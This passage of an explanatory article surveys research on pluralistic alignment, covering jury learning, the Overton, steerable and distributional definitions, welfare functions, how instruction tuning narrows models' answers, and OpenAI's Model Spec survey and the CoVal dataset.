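The Stanford Daily reported in October 2022 that the research team hoped to bring jury learning to platforms such as Reddit and Discord. There appears to be no public record of either platform adopting it. The Computer History Museum, which helped fund the work, described plans for visualisations that would let nontechnical users see how a jury reacts to a comment.

With newer language models, a practitioner who only wants a verdict may not need to model each annotator. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, identify common conditions in which language models predict a group's overall opinion better than human annotators do, even annotators from that group. Since a jury's verdict depends mostly on group averages, a practitioner could ask a language model for those averages and weight them by each group's seats on the jury. The practitioner wouldn't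 have to store a profile of each annotator, but would no longer see which individuals dissent. A platform could also claim to represent a group without asking any of its members.

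## 2023 to 2026: from labels to the values of language models

A toxicity classifier judges comments that people wrote, while a chatbot writes the text itself and often answers questions on which its users disagree. Developers still train the two in similar ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and is then used to score new responses. The developer adjusts the chatbot until its responses score highly.

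The reward model works much like the aggregated label. If 60% of annotators want firm opinions and 40% want neutrality, a standard reward model will usually score the firm answer higher, and the chatbot will learn to give firm answers to everyone.

Gordon took up this problem as the fourth of twelve authors on *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting a model to the "average" preference treats differences between people as noise, as Gordon had already argued about majority labels. They call the alternative pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values. They define what would make a model pluralistic and describe how to test it, but don't decide whose values a model should follow.

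### Three kinds of pluralistic model

One survey question in their experiments asks whether divorce is morally acceptable. The paper's three definitions would have a model answer it differently.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question together. It might explain why many people accept divorce, why some religious traditions forbid it, and why others don't consider it a moral question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add limits, such as safety rules. To score a model, researchers could survey people and group their answers into a window. Precision would be the share of the model's answers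 that fall inside the window, and recall the share of the window that the model covers.

A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user or developer chooses. It would explain why the Church considers marriage permanent if asked for a traditional Catholic view, and defend the right to leave a marriage if asked for a secular liberal one. The authors worry that training can fix a model so firmly in one outlook that nobody can steer it to another. They cite research showing that many language models lean towards the views of white, male, liberal and wealthy Americans.

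A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 65% of Americans called divorce acceptable, 20% called it unacceptable and 15% said it wasn't a moral issue, the model would give those answers in about 65, 20 and 15 of every 100 runs. This would help a researcher testing a survey, but an individual user would receive an opinion at random. The authors accept that such a model would be a poor design for customer support.

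A model can't always satisfy all three definitions. In this example, the distributional model gives the "unacceptable" answer once in five runs, while the Overton model includes it every time.

### Benchmarks and the welfare function

Most benchmarks rank models by a single number, but a multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each goal. Suppose model A scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, B scores 70 on both, and C scores 65 on both. B ranks above C because it scores higher on both goals, but A and B cannot be ranked against each other until someone decides how much each goal matters.

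A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adapt to different trade-offs between objectives, for example by putting harmlessness first for a children's tutor and helpfulness first for a security researcher. In 2024 the authors knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models.

The jury-pluralistic benchmark extends jury learning to chatbots. A researcher chooses a jury, estimates how each juror would rate a response, and combines the ratings with a welfare function, a rule that turns several people's ratings into one score. Jury learning took the average within each jury. Sorensen and colleagues make the rule a second choice, alongside the choice of jurors, and suggest this family of functions for n jurors with ratings j₁ to jₙ:

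w = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality. At 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. At 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the rule uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratings. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the rating of the least satisfied juror.

Suppose three jurors rate two responses:

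| Ratings | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | α = 2 | Lowest rating (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The first response delights two people and fails the third. It wins on the average, but loses once α passes about 0.4. The paper also suggests counting the jurors whose rating exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the second response wins by three jurors to two, and with a threshold of 0.7, the first wins by two to none. The same jury can therefore support either response, so readers would need to know both the jury and the rule to understand the decision.

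The formula requires positive ratings that mean the same thing to everyone. If one juror rates more harshly than the others, the lowest rating may come from that juror rather than from the person the response serves worst. Prediction errors are another problem. Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger errors for annotators who disagree more with everyone else, and a rule that follows the least satisfied juror will often depend on predictions for those people. Sorensen and colleagues recommend checking predicted ratings with real annotators where possible.

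*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* notes that researchers can also add up predictions about individuals to estimate the spread of opinion in a group, which a test of distributional pluralism requires.

### Whether training narrows a model's answers

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. This stage, pretraining, encourages it to give each answer about as often as the people who wrote the text did. The later stages, which teach it to follow instructions and produce preferred responses, don't encourage this, so Sorensen and colleagues suspected that these stages reduce distributional pluralism.

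To test this, they gave models 741 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test. They averaged the probability each model assigned to each option over five prompts and compared it with the percentage of people who chose that option. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two sets of percentages match and rises as they diverge.

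| Model | US survey answers: before | After | Personality test: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

GPT-3 moved closer to people on the personality test, but the authors couldn't confirm that OpenAI had made the "after" model from their "before" model. RLHF can't be the only cause of the other changes, because two versions of the original LLaMA that had only learned to follow instructions also moved away from the US answers. The distance rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one and 0.52 for the other.

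The pretrained models weren't close to Americans either. Japanese respondents were at a distance of 0.26 from American respondents, closer than even the best pretrained model. Overconfidence may also explain part of the later change. If a population splits 60 to 40, a model that splits its probability evenly will be closer to it than one that gives the majority's answer 95% of the time. The pretrained models did spread their probability much more evenly, with twice the entropy on average, and the authors say the role of entropy needs more study.

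These models were small, and developers have long since replaced them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which Gordon did not co-author, tested newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Many of the tasks gave a model a few of one person's answers and had it predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot response someone would prefer, which is close to what the tuning teaches. On tests of general ability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the tuned models could still learn from examples but had become worse at adapting to a particular person.

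As a remedy, the researchers assembled more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including opinion surveys and random draws of numbers, and trained the pretrained models further on some of them. On multiple-choice tasks left out of this training, the new models were about as accurate as the pretrained ones in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, for example, Gemma's accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 42.1% after pretraining alone and 40.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. The probabilities the new models gave to people's actual answers improved in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The method also brought models' answers closer to the spread of human answers on new datasets, which no training method known to the roadmap's authors in 2024 had been designed to do.

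Training language models on problems with one right answer may make them worse at predicting how much annotators will disagree. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (2025) reports that models struggle with this. The kind of reasoning they learn from automatically checkable problems, such as mathematics, improved their performance in general but harmed these predictions. This doesn't contradict Amin and colleagues' finding that language models can estimate a group's overall opinion well, since a model can estimate the average accurately while misjudging how much opinions vary.

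### Workshops and a tutorial

Gordon was one of nine organisers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, held at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a keynote, and the programme included about forty papers. One of them, *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, presents a way to automatically extract the values expressed in a text and check which other texts support or conflict with them.

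At NeurIPS a year later, on 2 December 2025, Gordon taught "Pluralistic and Collective Alignment", a 35-minute part of a tutorial on human-AI alignment. ICML scheduled a second workshop, *Pluralistic Alignment*, for 11 July 2026 in Seoul. Its programme listed Gordon as a speaker but not as an organiser. The organisers wanted to draw on existing methods of governance and consensus-building, and invited papers on disagreement among annotators and on AI systems that represent values some cultures find offensive.

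### Objections to pluralistic alignment

Overton pluralism can produce false balance, in which a model presents a weak position as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models were bad at expressing certainty. Under their definition, an answer is reasonable if enough people agree with it, so a popular falsehood could qualify even when the evidence against it is conclusive. Developers could exclude it with one of the additional limits the definition allows, but they would then be deciding what is reasonable.

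The authors admit that the Overton window is hard to define, and that choosing which perspectives a steerable model may adopt raises the same difficulty. They ask developers to justify these decisions openly. As in the defence of jury learning, the company makes the final decision.

Some philosophers hold that certain values can't be traded off. A believer may think that no amount of helpfulness makes up for blasphemy, so a welfare function that balances the two misrepresents the believer's view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* concedes that its trade-off benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with this position. A multi-objective benchmark avoids the problem if it keeps the scores separate, and an Overton-pluralistic response can describe both values without weighing them. But a model that must either write a blasphemous joke or refuse has to put one value first.

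Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher also listed as a speaker at the 2026 workshop, has warned about superficial pluralism. For example, a chatbot could offer Catholic and secular answers while its developer alone decided which perspectives to include and how to represent them, and the Catholic answer might be a caricature. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that steering by broad categories risks stereotyping people, and suggest testing combinations of traits as well as single ones. This may make the answers more accurate, but it doesn't give the people represented a say in them.

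A different objection is that many disagreements between annotators have little to do with values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in datasets of preferred responses into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as unclear requests or differing tastes in style. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes rate greetings and routine facts only because the task requires a rating. A jury built from such data could represent opinions that nobody holds.

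Asking people to label the same item twice, as the disagreement deconvolution does, would expose some of these empty ratings, but not an annotator who misreads an instruction the same way each time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes inferring each annotator's unstated rules from their labels to distinguish misread policies, which need clearer wording, from clashes of values, which call for deliberation. Gordon's recent work with OpenAI takes the more direct approach of asking people for their reasons.

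### Asking people for their reasons

The 2025 survey that Gordon worked on at OpenAI tested the company's Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each read between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

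On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement may be partly circular, since OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation of the document.

The team turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model searched for patterns and tested possible amendments. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments. Only the researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without checking the final wording with participants. The project gave the public some influence over a chatbot's default behaviour,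 but it concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research.

CoVal, the dataset that Gordon and four co-authors released in January 2026, also records disagreement about what makes a good answer. Participants ranked the responses, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues released a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

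One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, a criterion against unrequested moral or religious commentary and one for including relevant Islamic context both have positive average ratings, although the two are in tension. The core version includes neither. Another prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants approved of a criterion for presenting arguments on both sides and disapproved of one for taking a clear, one-sided stance. The core version includes a criterion for thorough pros and cons, so a model trained on it would learn something close to Overton pluralism on this question.

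A response's score against the full version is the sum of what each criterion it meets counts for. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 therefore counts for 10. So does one that a participant writes and rates at 10, because nobody else saw the criteria that participants added. This lets unusual views affect the score, but it also gives one enthusiast as much weight as 16 moderate supporters. A criterion that half the raters score at 10 and half at −10 counts for nothing, so the score ignores the most divisive criteria, much as a majority label would. The dataset includes the individual ratings for anyone who wants to combine them differently.

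The test of the scores used new responses to 140 prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Given two responses, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The disagreement deconvolution showed a similar gap in toxicity classifiers. The core version did about as well as the full one, which suggests that the extra criteria add little to predicting the crowd's ranking. They are mainly useful for showing what people disagree about.

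Other researchers have begun to build on CoVal. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), participants ranked CoVal's four responses and then used a tool that displays the decisions behind each one. One participant said that the ranked responses contained many assumptions, and that seeing the decisions made it easier to find where a model had gone wrong. Such comments suggest that annotators can explain more than a ranking records, but the comments can't show whether a model trained on the explanations would serve people better.
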